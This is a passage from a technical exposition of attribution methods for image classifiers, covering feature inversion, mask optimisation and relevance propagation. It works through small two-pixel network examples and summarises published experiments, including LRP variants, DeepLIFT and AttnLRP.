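A related search looks for an image that reproduces a layer's response to a given photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from noise and minimise

‖F(x) − F(x₀)‖² / ‖F(x₀)‖² + penalties for unnatural images

where x₀ is the photograph and F gives the outputs of the chosen layer. One penalty keeps pixel values in a normal range, and the other, called total variation, discourages differences between neighbouring pixels. The result shows what information about the photograph survives up to that layer. It does not show which of that information the classifier uses.

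They inverted every layer of a network like CaffeNet for 100 photographs. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were faithful but became fuzzier in deeper layers. Reconstructions from the 1,000 class scores still contained recognisable parts, though a flamingo could appear several times at different positions and sizes. For one photograph, they show five clearly different images with almost the same scores.

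Their error measurements also quantify the dilemma about priors. They divided the error by the average distance between the layer's responses to different photographs. At the last layer, the average error was 5.3% with the weakest of three smoothing penalties and 8.5% with the strongest. They still chose the strongest for this layer because its images were easier to interpret. With a much weaker penalty, the images matched the layer's response accurately but looked almost nothing like photographs.

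Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from a classifier's representations. It recovered the colours and rough outlines of photographs even from the class probabilities. As with a generator, some of the detail may come from what the second network learned about photographs in general.

### Learning a mask

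Mask optimisation starts from a photograph and gives each pixel a value m between 0 (hidden) and 1 (kept). With a constant colour or noise as the baseline b, the masked pixel is

m × (original value) + (1 − m) × b

With blur as the baseline, a lower value of m means a stronger blur. Fong and Vedaldi express their deletion game as a search for the mask that minimises

P(car) for the masked image + λ × sum of (1 − m)

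The second term is the area term, and it makes hiding pixels costly. For the preservation game, the search minimises

−P(car) for the masked image + λ × sum of m

so keeping pixels is costly instead. Fong and Vedaldi used probabilities, so a deletion mask can also succeed by making another class more likely.

The balance between the two terms is largely arbitrary. In the two-pixel network, with a black baseline and the score in place of the probability, the best deletion mask depends on λ as follows:

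| λ | Left pixel | Right pixel | Score after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Deleted | Deleted | 0 |
| 0.9 | Kept | Dimmed from 1.0 to 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | Kept | Kept | 1.6 |

The middle row is surprising because deleting the right pixel completely would raise the score to 2.2. Dimming it to 0.4 reduces its contribution to neuron A but leaves it just bright enough to keep neuron B off. The search found a shade of grey that happens to work for this network, and it would be misleading to call the right pixel "evidence for a car" on that basis.

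### When a mask fools the network

The same effect can be extreme in large networks. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too faint to see, calculated to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Finding one means searching for a small change with a large effect on the output, which is also the goal of the deletion game.

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the class score. Suppose a grey-scale picture has 50,000 pixels of brightness 0.5, half with a gradient of 0.02 and half with −0.02. A mask with a black baseline can only darken pixels, which lowers the score where the gradient is positive. Darkening those 25,000 pixels by 0.01 each would reduce the score by roughly 25,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 5. If the other scores stayed the same, the odds of the class would fall by a factor of about 150, although the area term would count only 1% of the picture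 as deleted. The mask would look like faint noise and would not identify any object.

Fong and Vedaldi found such artefacts in practice. One mask lowered the network's confidence that a photograph showed a cup by adding swirls along the rim. Another added sharp shapes to the sky instead of deleting the pole. Constant colours and noise produced artefacts more easily than blur, because they can create sharp contrasts.

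Fong and Vedaldi used three defences. The mask has only 28 × 28 values, which the program enlarges to the size of the photograph and blurs, so it cannot contain fine patterns. A total-variation term keeps the mask smooth. The program also shifts the mask by a few random pixels at each step, so the mask must work in slightly different positions. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) calls these measures key to producing visually compelling explanations. They are therefore also a prior on the shape of the evidence. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method failed to highlight very small objects, which they attributed to the area and smoothness terms.

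To test whether the masks still depended on artefacts, they simplified them into plain black-and-white shapes and applied these to 5,000 photographs. The class probability fell quickly whether they filled the hidden regions with blur, a constant colour or noise, although they had learned the masks with blur alone. A mask that worked only because of one delicate pattern should fail when its shape is simplified and the filling is changed. This is good evidence that the masks cover regions that matter, but all three fillings are unnatural, and the network may react to them in similar ways.

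A person can also check a mask by editing the photograph. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each by hand, and blurring the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more. In a picture of a truck, another method had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

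### Masks of a fixed area

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the earlier objective combines a change in class probability, a number of hidden pixels and a degree of smoothness, which have no common unit and so no meaningful sum. Different values of λ also give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. They instead search for the mask that keeps the score highest while preserving a fixed share of the picture, such as 10%.

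Fong and colleagues' program enforces the area by sorting the mask values from smallest to largest and comparing them with a list in which 90% are zeros and 10% are ones. Any difference adds a penalty, which also pushes the values towards 0 or 1. The penalty still has a weight, but they make it as large as the calculation allows, so it has little influence on which mask is chosen. For smoothness, the program builds the mask by placing a soft-edged disc around each point of a coarser grid and taking the largest value at each pixel. They proved that such a mask cannot change more abruptly than the edge of the disc.

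They repeat the search for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and select the smallest mask that restores the original score. In principle, no smaller mask could restore it. This conclusion holds only if the search found the best mask of each size, which gradient-based optimisation cannot guarantee. It also applies only to sufficiently smooth masks.

In one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than keeping all of it. Similarly, the two-pixel network's car score rises when only the left pixel is kept. A preservation mask can therefore leave out evidence against the class as well as irrelevant background, without distinguishing the two. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, larger masks never scored lower than smaller ones, up to the size at which the original score returned. Evidence thus seems to accumulate steadily in most cases, though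 Fong and colleagues searched separately for each area's mask, so a smaller mask need not lie inside a larger one.

They also applied masks to feature maps inside a network. In one GoogLeNet example, 25 of the 528 maps in a late layer were enough to restore the class score. A list of selected maps means little to a person, so they used feature inversion to turn the maps back into a picture. Comparing this picture with one made from all 528 maps shows roughly which visual features the mask kept.

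### Finer masks without artefacts

Smooth masks cannot trace thin structures such as a wire fence or a small blood vessel. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) proposes giving every pixel and colour channel its own mask value and constraining the network's neurons instead of the mask. During the search, no neuron should become more active than it was for the original photograph. If one does, the backward pass sets the gradient through it to zero, so the gradient no longer favours activating it further. The forward pass is unchanged, so the method still explains the original network.

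The test of the defence used 1,000 photographs that networks had classified with at least 99.5% confidence. The target for each was a class that was not in the picture, usually the one with the lowest probability. The search started from a blank grey image and could reveal any amount of the photograph. Without the defence, it produced the absent class for all 1,000 photographs on each of four networks. In one case, the image produced from a photograph of a lizard was classified as "limousine" with a probability of 1. With the defence, the success rate was 0.2% on VGG16 and zero on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet.

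Without the defence, choosing how much of each pixel to reveal could support any answer, so an unconstrained mask that preserves the correct class is poor evidence that the visible pixels matter. However, the defence also rules out a real kind of influence. In the two-pixel network, hiding the right pixel activates neuron B, which was inactive in the original image. The defence excludes this activation as invented evidence, even though the activation correctly shows that the right pixel was suppressing the score.

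Unlike a single mask, separate masks for each colour can also indicate whether a classifier relies on colour. Explanations of school buses kept the yellow, while those of minivans consisted mostly of edges and often lost their colour. When Wagner and colleagues swapped the colour channels of the photographs, only 8.3% of the correctly classified school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans. The samples were small (42 buses and 21 minivans), but this test did not depend on the masks.

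*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) applies the mask to shearlets instead of pixels. An image can be written as a sum of wavelets, which are small ripples of different sizes and positions. Shearlets are similar building blocks, but they include long, thin ones at many angles, so they represent edges more compactly. The method gives each shearlet a mask value, then searches for an image that uses few shearlets and little total brightness but keeps the class probability high. The result can keep a harp and remove the child playing it, even where the two overlap.

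Kolek and colleagues define artefacts as edges that appear in the explanation but not in the photograph, and measure them with a hallucination score:

(number of new edge pixels) / (number of edge pixels in the photograph)

They also proved that masking shearlets cannot create an edge in an idealised image with unlimited resolution. In a smooth area, the shearlets' contributions shrink very rapidly as the shearlets get smaller, whereas at an edge they shrink slowly. A mask multiplies each contribution by a number between 0 and 1, which cannot turn a rapid decline into a slow one. A pixel mask with a sharp boundary, however, can create an edge, such as an outline on an empty sky.

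Real images have limited resolution, so Kolek and colleagues also measured the score on 500 photographs. Pixel masks without smoothness constraints had extremely high scores, and one created an artificial barn. Smooth masks had scores near zero. Wavelet and shearlet masks scored somewhat higher than smooth masks, but their worst scores were far lower than those of unconstrained pixel masks. The score does not cover every artefact. Shearlet masks can distort colours where the original colour is unimportant to the classifier, and a network could also respond to a faint texture that no edge detector picks up.

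### Cost and competing solutions

Each step of an input optimisation takes at least as much computation as a complete saliency map. Fong and Vedaldi use 300 steps per photograph. The fixed-area method uses 1,600 steps per mask, or 9,600 for all six areas. The shearlet method uses 300 steps, each averaged over 16 random fillings, which makes 4,800 passes in each direction. Kolek and colleagues timed several methods on MobileNetV3-Small, a compact classifier:

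| Method | Seconds per image | Multiple of Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.13 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.31 | 2 |
| Wavelet mask | 7.99 | 61 |
| Smooth mask of fixed area | 11.61 | 89 |
| Shearlet mask | 54.26 | 417 |

Integrated gradients also needs many passes, but these are independent and can run in parallel, whereas each optimisation step has to wait for the previous one. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* avoids the wait by training a second network to predict the mask directly, which moves the computation to training. Activation maximisation and feature inversion can also take hundreds of steps, but a class image has to be computed only once per class, not for every photograph.

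Input optimisation can give more than one answer, even with more computation. With deep networks, these objectives have many local optima, which are solutions that no small step improves although a better one exists elsewhere. The starting image, the step size and the random shifts can all affect which optimum the search reaches. The result also depends on the choice between deletion and preservation. Wagner and colleagues found that deletion masks generally marked fewer pixels, because the evidence for a class is easier to destroy than to maintain.

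Even a perfect search could find several equally good solutions. If either of two identical wheels is enough for a high car score, the preservation game can keep either one, and a heatmap that shows only that wheel wrongly suggests that the other is irrelevant. The deletion game would have to hide both. The best pair of regions also may not include the best single region, because some evidence is useful only in combination. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches directly for sets of a fixed size, using only forward passes, but it too returns the best set found within a limited budget. Anyone can verify the effect of hiding or keeping a mask's regions with a given baseline by running one more forward pass, but the mask by itself cannot show that no other regions would have done as well.

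## Propagation-based methods: sharing the score out backwards

Propagation-based methods need about as much computation as a saliency map, but they change the calculation in the backward pass. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change only how it handles ReLUs, and their pixel values do not sum to a defined quantity. LRP divides the score among the pixels, while DeepLIFT divides a difference between two scores.

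### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, and Springenberg and others later combined it with the ordinary gradient to make guided backpropagation. Both methods multiply by the weights at each weighted sum, as the gradient does. Suppose a ReLU's input was z in the forward pass, and the signal g reaches it in the backward pass. The ReLU then passes back:

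| Method | Signal passed back |
|---|---|
| True gradient | g if z > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolution | g if g > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | g if z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0 |

Deconvolution therefore ignores whether the neuron fired. In the two-pixel network, the car score is A + 4B, where A is ReLU(3 × left + right) and B is ReLU(2 × left − right). For the original image (left 0.2, right 1.0), B is inactive and the gradient is 3 for the left pixel and 1 for the right. Deconvolution lets the signal through B anyway and gives 11 and −3. In a network with pooling layers, deconvolution's result still depends on the image, because it sends the signal back to the positions where the largest values were in each pooling layer.

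Guided backpropagation agrees with the gradient in this example, but not when a neuron lowers the class score. Suppose the truck score is A − 4B and the left pixel is 0.6, so that both neurons fire. The gradient is then −5 for the left pixel and 5 for the right. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both discard the negative signal at B and give 3 for the left pixel and 1 for the right. The left pixel therefore appears to support "truck", although brightening it lowers the truck score.

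Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that the pixel values produced by deconvolution have no defined meaning, except that they should form a pattern people can interpret. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, show a possible consequence with a photograph of a dog and a cat, for which the guided backpropagation maps for "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat" highlight the same areas.

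### Conservation and the basic LRP rule

LRP passes back shares of the score, known as relevance, instead of rates of change. Bach and colleagues require the total to be the same in every layer:

score = sum of relevance in the last hidden layer = ... = sum of relevance over all pixels

This requirement, conservation, rules out very little. Montavon and colleagues note that a method could satisfy it by giving the entire score to the first pixel or dividing it equally among all pixels. Bach and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which each input's share is proportional to the absolute size of its contribution. All the shares then have the same sign as the score, so no pixel can count as evidence against the class. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy.

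Their basic rule keeps the signs. An input with value x_i and weight w_ij contributes z_ij = x_i × w_ij to neuron j. Adding up all the contributions and the bias gives z_j. The relevance that neuron j passes to input i is

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

and the input's own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. A ReLU has one input and one output, so all its relevance goes straight through.

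If the left pixel is 0.6 and the right is 1.0, A is 2.8, B is 0.2 and the car score is 3.6. A receives a relevance of 2.8 and B receives 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. A passes 1.8 to the left pixel and 1.0 to the right. B's contributions are 1.2 and −1.0, which sum to 0.2, so it passes 0.8 × 1.2/0.2 = 4.8 to the left pixel and 0.8 × (−1.0)/0.2 = −4.0 to the right. The totals are 6.6 for the left pixel and −3.0 for the right. Gradient times input gives the same values, as it does for any ReLU network when the basic rule is applied throughout.

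The right pixel's relevance is negative because it works against B, which supports the class. A pixel can also receive negative relevance by supporting a neuron that counts against the class. A pixel that works against such a neuron receives positive relevance because the two negative signs cancel. For example, Bach and colleagues observe that part of the evidence for a handwritten "1" is the absence of the horizontal bar at the top that would make it a "7". Like gradient times input, the basic rule can assign relevance to this absence only if empty pixels have a nonzero value.

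### Rules that limit large shares

B had a relevance of only 0.8 but passed on 4.8 and −4.0, because its two contributions almost cancelled. As z_j approaches zero, these amounts grow without limit. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero:

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε × sign of z_j) × R_j

Some relevance disappears as a result, and with a very large ε almost none reaches the pixels.

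The alpha-beta rule, also from Bach and colleagues, divides the positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i←j = (α × z⁺_ij / z⁺_j + β × z⁻_ij / z⁻_j) × R_j, with α + β = 1

Here z⁺_j is the sum of the positive contributions and z⁻_j the sum of the negative ones. Common choices are α = 2 with β = −1, and α = 1 with β = 0, which ignores negative contributions.

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), an overview chapter, added the gamma rule, which strengthens positive weights by an adjustable amount:

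R_i←j = x_i × (w_ij + γ × w⁺_ij) / (sum of the same expression over all inputs) × R_j

where w⁺_ij equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The rules divide B's relevance of 0.8 as follows:

| Rule | Left pixel | Right pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.8 | −4.0 | 0.8 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.2 | 2.4 | −2.0 | 0.4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.37 | −0.57 | 0.8 |
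| Alpha-beta, α = 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

As γ grows, the gamma rule approaches the last row. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) proves limits on how large relevance can become. With α = 1, each pixel's share of a positive score lies between zero and the whole score, however large the network's weights are. With α = 2, the limit is also independent of the weights but grows fourfold with each layer, so it restricts relevance little in a deep network. The gradient and the epsilon rule have no limit that is independent of the weights.

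Bounded values make a heatmap more stable, for example when a user averages it over several altered copies of an image. But the rule with α = 1 keeps values bounded by leaving out real effects, such as the right pixel's suppression of B. It also assumes that the neurons it starts from have positive values. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that a negative class score can reverse the sign of every value in the heatmap.

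### Pixels and biases

Hidden neurons with ReLUs never have negative values, but pixels can be negative after rescaling. Montavon and colleagues therefore derived a separate rule for the first layer, using the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, l and h:

R_i←j = (z_ij − l × w⁺_ij − h × w⁻_ij) / (sum of the same expression over all pixels) × R_j

The numerator is the difference between the pixel's contribution and the lowest contribution it could have made. That lowest contribution comes from the darkest possible pixel if the weight is positive and from the brightest if it is negative.

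This rule can credit a pixel for being black even when black is stored as zero. The ideal car for the two-pixel network has a white left pixel and a black right one, which gives B a relevance of 8. The basic rule assigns all 8 to the left pixel. The pixel rule assigns a third of the 8 to the right pixel, because a white right pixel would have reduced B.

Biases can absorb relevance on the way to the pixels. If neuron A had a bias of 1, the score would be 2.6, but the pixels of the original image would receive a total of only 1.6, as with gradient times input, and the remaining 1.0 would stay with the bias. With a bias of −1, the score would be 0.6 and the pixels would still receive 1.6, so the bias would have added 1.0 of relevance.

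*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to handle the bias. A program can treat the bias as an extra neuron that keeps its share, so the total is conserved only when the biases are included. It can instead divide the bias's share equally among the inputs, but an input of zero may then receive relevance, which the next step back divides by a number close to zero. Leaving the bias out of the denominator prevents it from absorbing relevance but can reverse signs. An LRP heatmap that does not sum to the score is therefore not necessarily faulty, although the missing part can be large.

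### Deep Taylor decomposition

The original rules were plausible conventions, and Montavon and colleagues tried to give them a mathematical basis. They started from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slope at a nearby point r:

S(x) ≈ S(r) + sum over pixels of (x_p − r_p) × ∂S/∂x_p at r

If r is a root point, where S(r) = 0, the terms of the sum can serve as the pixels' relevance. In their illustration, r is the same photograph with the building blurred out. Finding a suitable root point for a whole network is difficult, and Bach and colleagues had already noted that a root point near the original image may look identical to it.

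Deep Taylor decomposition applies the expansion to one neuron at a time, so each root point only has to be a set of inputs at which that neuron stops firing. With pixels of 0.6 and 1.0, B stops firing wherever the right pixel is twice as bright as the left. Each way of choosing a root point leads to a different rule:

| Choice of root point | Root point | Left pixel's share | Right pixel's share |
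|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels at zero (basic rule) | 0, 0 | 600% | −500% |
| Nearest root point | 0.52, 1.04 | 80% | 20% |
| Darken only pixels with positive weights (α = 1) | 0.5, 1.0 | 100% | 0% |

The nearest root point is not a possible image, because its right pixel is brighter than white. Montavon and colleagues therefore chose rules according to the values a layer's inputs can take. For a network with one layer of ReLUs and no positive biases, they proved that these rules conserve relevance and never make it negative.

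They tested this on a network trained to output 100 if an image contained a digit from 0 to 3 beside another digit, and 0 otherwise. Expanding the whole network around an approximate nearest root point left an average gap of 24.5 between the output and the sum of the heatmap's values. Deep Taylor decomposition left no gap. To extend the rules to deeper networks, they assumed that each neuron's relevance equals its value times a positive factor that is roughly constant near the image.

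Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that this theory does not justify the rules. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is only guaranteed to be exact if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. They prove that working layer by layer cannot enlarge this region.

Their main objection concerns the root points. If a layer's root points stay fixed when its input changes slightly, the method reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the image and the root point. This is essentially gradient times input, and deep Taylor decomposition was meant to avoid the noise of that method. If the root points move with the input, their movement adds a term to the relevance that the theory barely restricts, so a suitable choice of root points could justify any heatmap.

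Sixt and Landgraf also computed root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network. With all four rules they tried, some root points fell outside the input's linear region. Some root points produced exactly the same output as the input, so they could not explain that output. The experiment does not measure how common the problem is in trained image classifiers, but the dilemma does not depend on it. Their argument removes a reason for trusting LRP's rules without showing that the heatmaps are wrong, so the case for any particular rule has to come from tests.

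### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT, which runs the network on both the image and a reference image. It then divides the difference between the two scores among the pixels:

sum of contributions = S(image) − S(reference)

At a weighted sum, an input's contribution is its weight times the change in its value, so the bias cancels out. At a ReLU, the simplest version replaces the slope with a ratio:

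multiplier = (change in the ReLU's output) / (change in the ReLU's input)

The backward pass combines these multipliers with the weights in the same way that backpropagation combines slopes.

Going from a white reference to the original two-pixel image changes only the left pixel, from 1.0 to 0.2. The input to B's ReLU falls from 1.0 to −0.6 and its output from 1.0 to 0, so the multiplier is 1.0/1.6 = 0.625, although the slope at the actual image is zero. The left pixel contributes 3 × (−0.8) = −2.4 through A and 4 × 0.625 × 2 × (−0.8) = −4.0 through B. The total, −6.4, equals the change in score from 8 to 1.6.

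Integrated gradients gave the same result from a white baseline, but it needs many backward passes where DeepLIFT needs one. In networks with more layers, the two methods can give different results. DeepLIFT's result also depends on its reference image, and with a black one it misses B, as integrated gradients does.

### Different rules at different depths

Early applications of LRP used one rule throughout the network, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues explain why researchers moved away from this. Using the basic rule in every layer of a deep network produces the same speckle as gradient times input. The alpha-beta rule produces smoother heatmaps, but they highlight much the same regions whichever class the user asks about.

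Composite LRP applies different rules to different layers. It typically uses the epsilon or basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output, where each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. In the first layer it uses either the pixel rule or the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. Applying the flat rule to more of the early layers makes the heatmap coarser.

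Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared these strategies by measuring how much of a heatmap's positive relevance fell inside a box drawn around the object. They used VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and CaffeNet on about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, a collection whose images often show several kinds of object. Small objects are those whose boxes cover at most a quarter of the image:

| Method | ImageNet, all objects | ImageNet, small objects | Pascal VOC, small objects |
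|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (α = 2, flat first layer) | 71.4% | 39.7% | 30.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.0% | 31.2% | 21.2% |
| Alpha-beta throughout (α = 2) | 70.6% | 33.2% | 20.5% |
| Basic rule throughout | 63.2% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Relevance spread evenly | 54.7% | 12.8% | 10.0% |

The composite's advantage is clear for small objects but almost disappears when all ImageNet objects are included. On that full set, the study's other three composites scored about 69%, which is below guided backpropagation.

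Since a box does not mark the evidence the network used, Kohlbrenner and colleagues also covered either the object or the background with average colours. Covering the object lowered the class score more, so on average the networks relied mainly on the objects. But if a network uses the background in some photographs, the box-based measure gives a faithful heatmap a lower score for showing it.

Sixt and Landgraf add that such composites rely on convolutional networks mixing little information between distant parts of an image. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, they argue, the rules applied above it can only brighten or dim the cells of an 8 by 8 grid. The detail within each cell comes from the alpha-beta rule and does not depend on the class.

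Composite LRP also leaves many choices to the user. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so choosing among five rules for each layer allows more than 150 billion combinations, even before setting ε, γ or α. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, in a passage that Sixt and Landgraf quote, advises examining the properties of the layers and asking users which kind of explanation they find most understandable. This is reasonable advice for making heatmaps readable, but it favours rules that produce plausible heatmaps. Someone who adjusts the rules until the heatmap highlights the tumour has learned little about whether the classifier used the tumour.

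### Attention and AttnLRP

The rules above assume that a neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. In a vision transformer, an attention layer multiplies attention weights A by values V, the information that patches exchange, and both depend on the image. Each output is a sum of products, O_jp = sum over i of A_ji × V_ip. Applying the basic rule to A and V separately would assign the full relevance to each and double the total.

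Achtibat and colleagues avoid this in AttnLRP by dividing an output's relevance among the products and then splitting each product's share equally between its two factors:

R(A_ji) = sum over p of (A_ji × V_ip) / (2 × O_jp) × R_jp

They justify the equal split by noting that the product disappears if either factor is zero, so neither deserves more credit.

The attention weights come from a softmax, which needs a rule of its own. If its inputs are x_i and its outputs are s_i, the rule is

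R(x_i) = x_i × (R(s_i) − s_i × sum of the relevance of all outputs)

This rule does not conserve relevance among the inputs. A softmax whose N inputs are all zero still outputs 1/N for each, and Achtibat and colleagues treat this as a hidden bias that absorbs part of the relevance. In an example with a language model, two earlier methods that enforced strict conservation at the softmax produced relevance values as large as 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

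Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values for each patch to a standard size. AttnLRP passes relevance through the rescaling step unchanged, because a linear approximation at the actual input would assign almost all the relevance to the bias.

An older version of LRP for transformers treats attention weights as constants, as DAVE does, so it credits patches only for the information they pass on. AttnLRP also sends relevance to the calculations that set the attention weights. Achtibat and colleagues compared the two on the ViT-B-16 transformer, using a deletion test on 3,200 ImageNet photographs. The score is the gap between the results of removing the least relevant pixels first and removing the most relevant first. AttnLRP scored 6.19. The older version scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule, but 6.06 with the gamma rule in most layers outside attention. Gradient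 times input scored 0.80.

Almost all the improvement over the older version therefore came from the gamma rule, not from the new treatment of attention. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters. They chose γ = 0.25 for convolutional layers and 0.05 for other linear layers by searching over many settings, and they caution that other models may need different values.

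Another difficulty is that a vision transformer combines each patch's content with a code for its location, and relevance assigned to this code does not belong to any pixel. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) describes positional attribution as the "missing ingredient" in explaining transformers.

### DynamicLRP

Most LRP software defines rules for whole components, such as an attention block, so each new architecture may need new code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, instead define rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their program, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients. Its rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 networks, including VGG16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16.

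This record lacks some of the numbers that LRP needs. In an addition c = a + b, the gradient is 1 for both inputs, so the software does not need to store a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues back through the network until it finds stored values. It then uses these to recalculate a and b and complete the postponed division.

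Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing the relevance of a sum a + b according to the absolute sizes of a and b. If a is 3, b is −1 and the sum has a relevance of 2, a receives 1.5 and b receives 0.5, whereas the basic rule would give them 3 and −1. Both rules conserve relevance, but using absolute sizes gives b positive credit even though it lowered the sum. Bach and colleagues illustrated this problem in 2015, and it matters in transformers because they repeatedly add a layer's input to its output.

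DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a deletion test on ViT-B-16, but DynamicLRP was faster, processing 9.7 images per second compared with 6.0. On VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and an established LRP program scored 1.69. These scores are not comparable with the 6.19 above because the two studies removed parts of the image differently. The tie on ViT-B-16 is unsurprising because Lee and Millan Arias had set up DynamicLRP to behave like AttnLRP, without the softmax step. They used γ = 130 for the convolutional layer and γ = 0.001 for the other linear layers, whereas Achtibat and colleagues had chosen 0.25 and 0.05 for the same architecture.

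## What can be proved about where the methods agree

In ReLU networks, gradient times input and the basic LRP rule always give the same values, as they have in every example so far. They are the same calculation, although one multiplies slopes and the other divides up a score. If the network also has no biases, integrated gradients from an all-zero image gives these values too. Other methods can differ even in a network with two pixels and one ReLU.

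### Why basic LRP equals gradient times input

Shrikumar and colleagues proved the equality by working backwards from the score. In their argument, every neuron's relevance is its output a_j multiplied by the rate at which the score changes with that output:

R_j = a_j × ∂S/∂a_j

This holds at the top of the network, where LRP starts with the score itself and the rate is 1. Suppose it also holds for some neuron j with weighted sum z_j. The basic rule then passes input i the amount

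R_i←j = (x_i × w_ij / z_j) × a_j × ∂S/∂a_j

If the neuron is active, a_j equals z_j, so the two cancel and leave x_i × w_ij × ∂S/∂a_j. If it is inactive, it passes on neither relevance nor gradient. By the chain rule, adding up these amounts over all the neurons that input i feeds gives x_i × ∂S/∂x_i. The formula therefore holds one layer further down and, by repeating the step, at the pixels. It also holds through pooling, because both methods send everything to the position that had the largest value.

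*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to neurons that apply some other function f to their summed input z. Basic LRP then equals gradient times input with the slope of f replaced by the ratio f(z)/z. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that older networks often used, outputs 0.5 when z is zero. At z = 0.01 its slope is 0.25 but its ratio is about 50, so a few neurons with z near zero can dominate the heatmap. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gave no meaningful heatmaps for digit classifiers with sigmoids.

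The equality still holds when neurons have biases, as long as z_j includes them. A program that leaves the bias out of the denominator gets different values. In the earlier example, where neuron A has a bias of 1 and the score is 2.6, it would assign the pixels 0.975 and 1.625 instead of 0.6 and 1.0.

### Networks without biases

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every pixel by a positive number multiplies every neuron's sum by the same number. No neuron switches on or off, so the gradient is constant along the straight line from an all-zero image to the photograph. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along this line and multiplies it by the input, so it equals gradient times input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this fact to compute integrated gradients for such networks in a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT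 with an all-zero reference gives the same values.

A small network illustrates the agreement. Its score is

S = ReLU(2a + b) − ReLU(a + 2b)

and the image has a = 2 and b = 1, in units where pixels can exceed 1. The two sums are 5 and 4, so the score is 1. The gradient is 1 for pixel a and −1 for pixel b, and multiplying by the pixel values gives 2 and −1. Basic LRP starts with relevances of 5 and −4 for the two neurons. The neuron with 5 passes 4 to a and 1 to b, and the neuron with −4 passes −2 to each, so the totals are again 2 and −1. Deleting single pixels also gives these values: blacking out a lowers the score by 2, and blacking out b raises it by 1.

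The agreement with deletion has a different cause. Pixels cannot be negative here, so neither ReLU ever switches off and the network computes the linear function a − b. Ancona and colleagues proved that single-pixel deletion, gradient times input, basic LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the same result on a linear model when the baseline is zero. The two-pixel network from the earlier sections also has no biases, but deletion and gradient times input disagree on it because blacking out the right pixel switches on neuron B.

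Sensitivity analysis disagrees even on the linear network, since the squared gradients are 1 and 1. Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with a model that predicts future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient correctly shows that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investments are $100,000 and $1,000, it is also correct that the first accounts for $105,000 of the predicted $115,000.

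Other LRP rules also break the equality. If every layer uses only positive contributions, the neuron that counts against the class receives nothing, and the other neuron divides the score of 1 into 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b. Pixel b gets credit for a score that it lowers. The gamma rule lies between these results. Applied throughout this network, it gives b a relevance of

(γ − 1) / (1 + 5γ)

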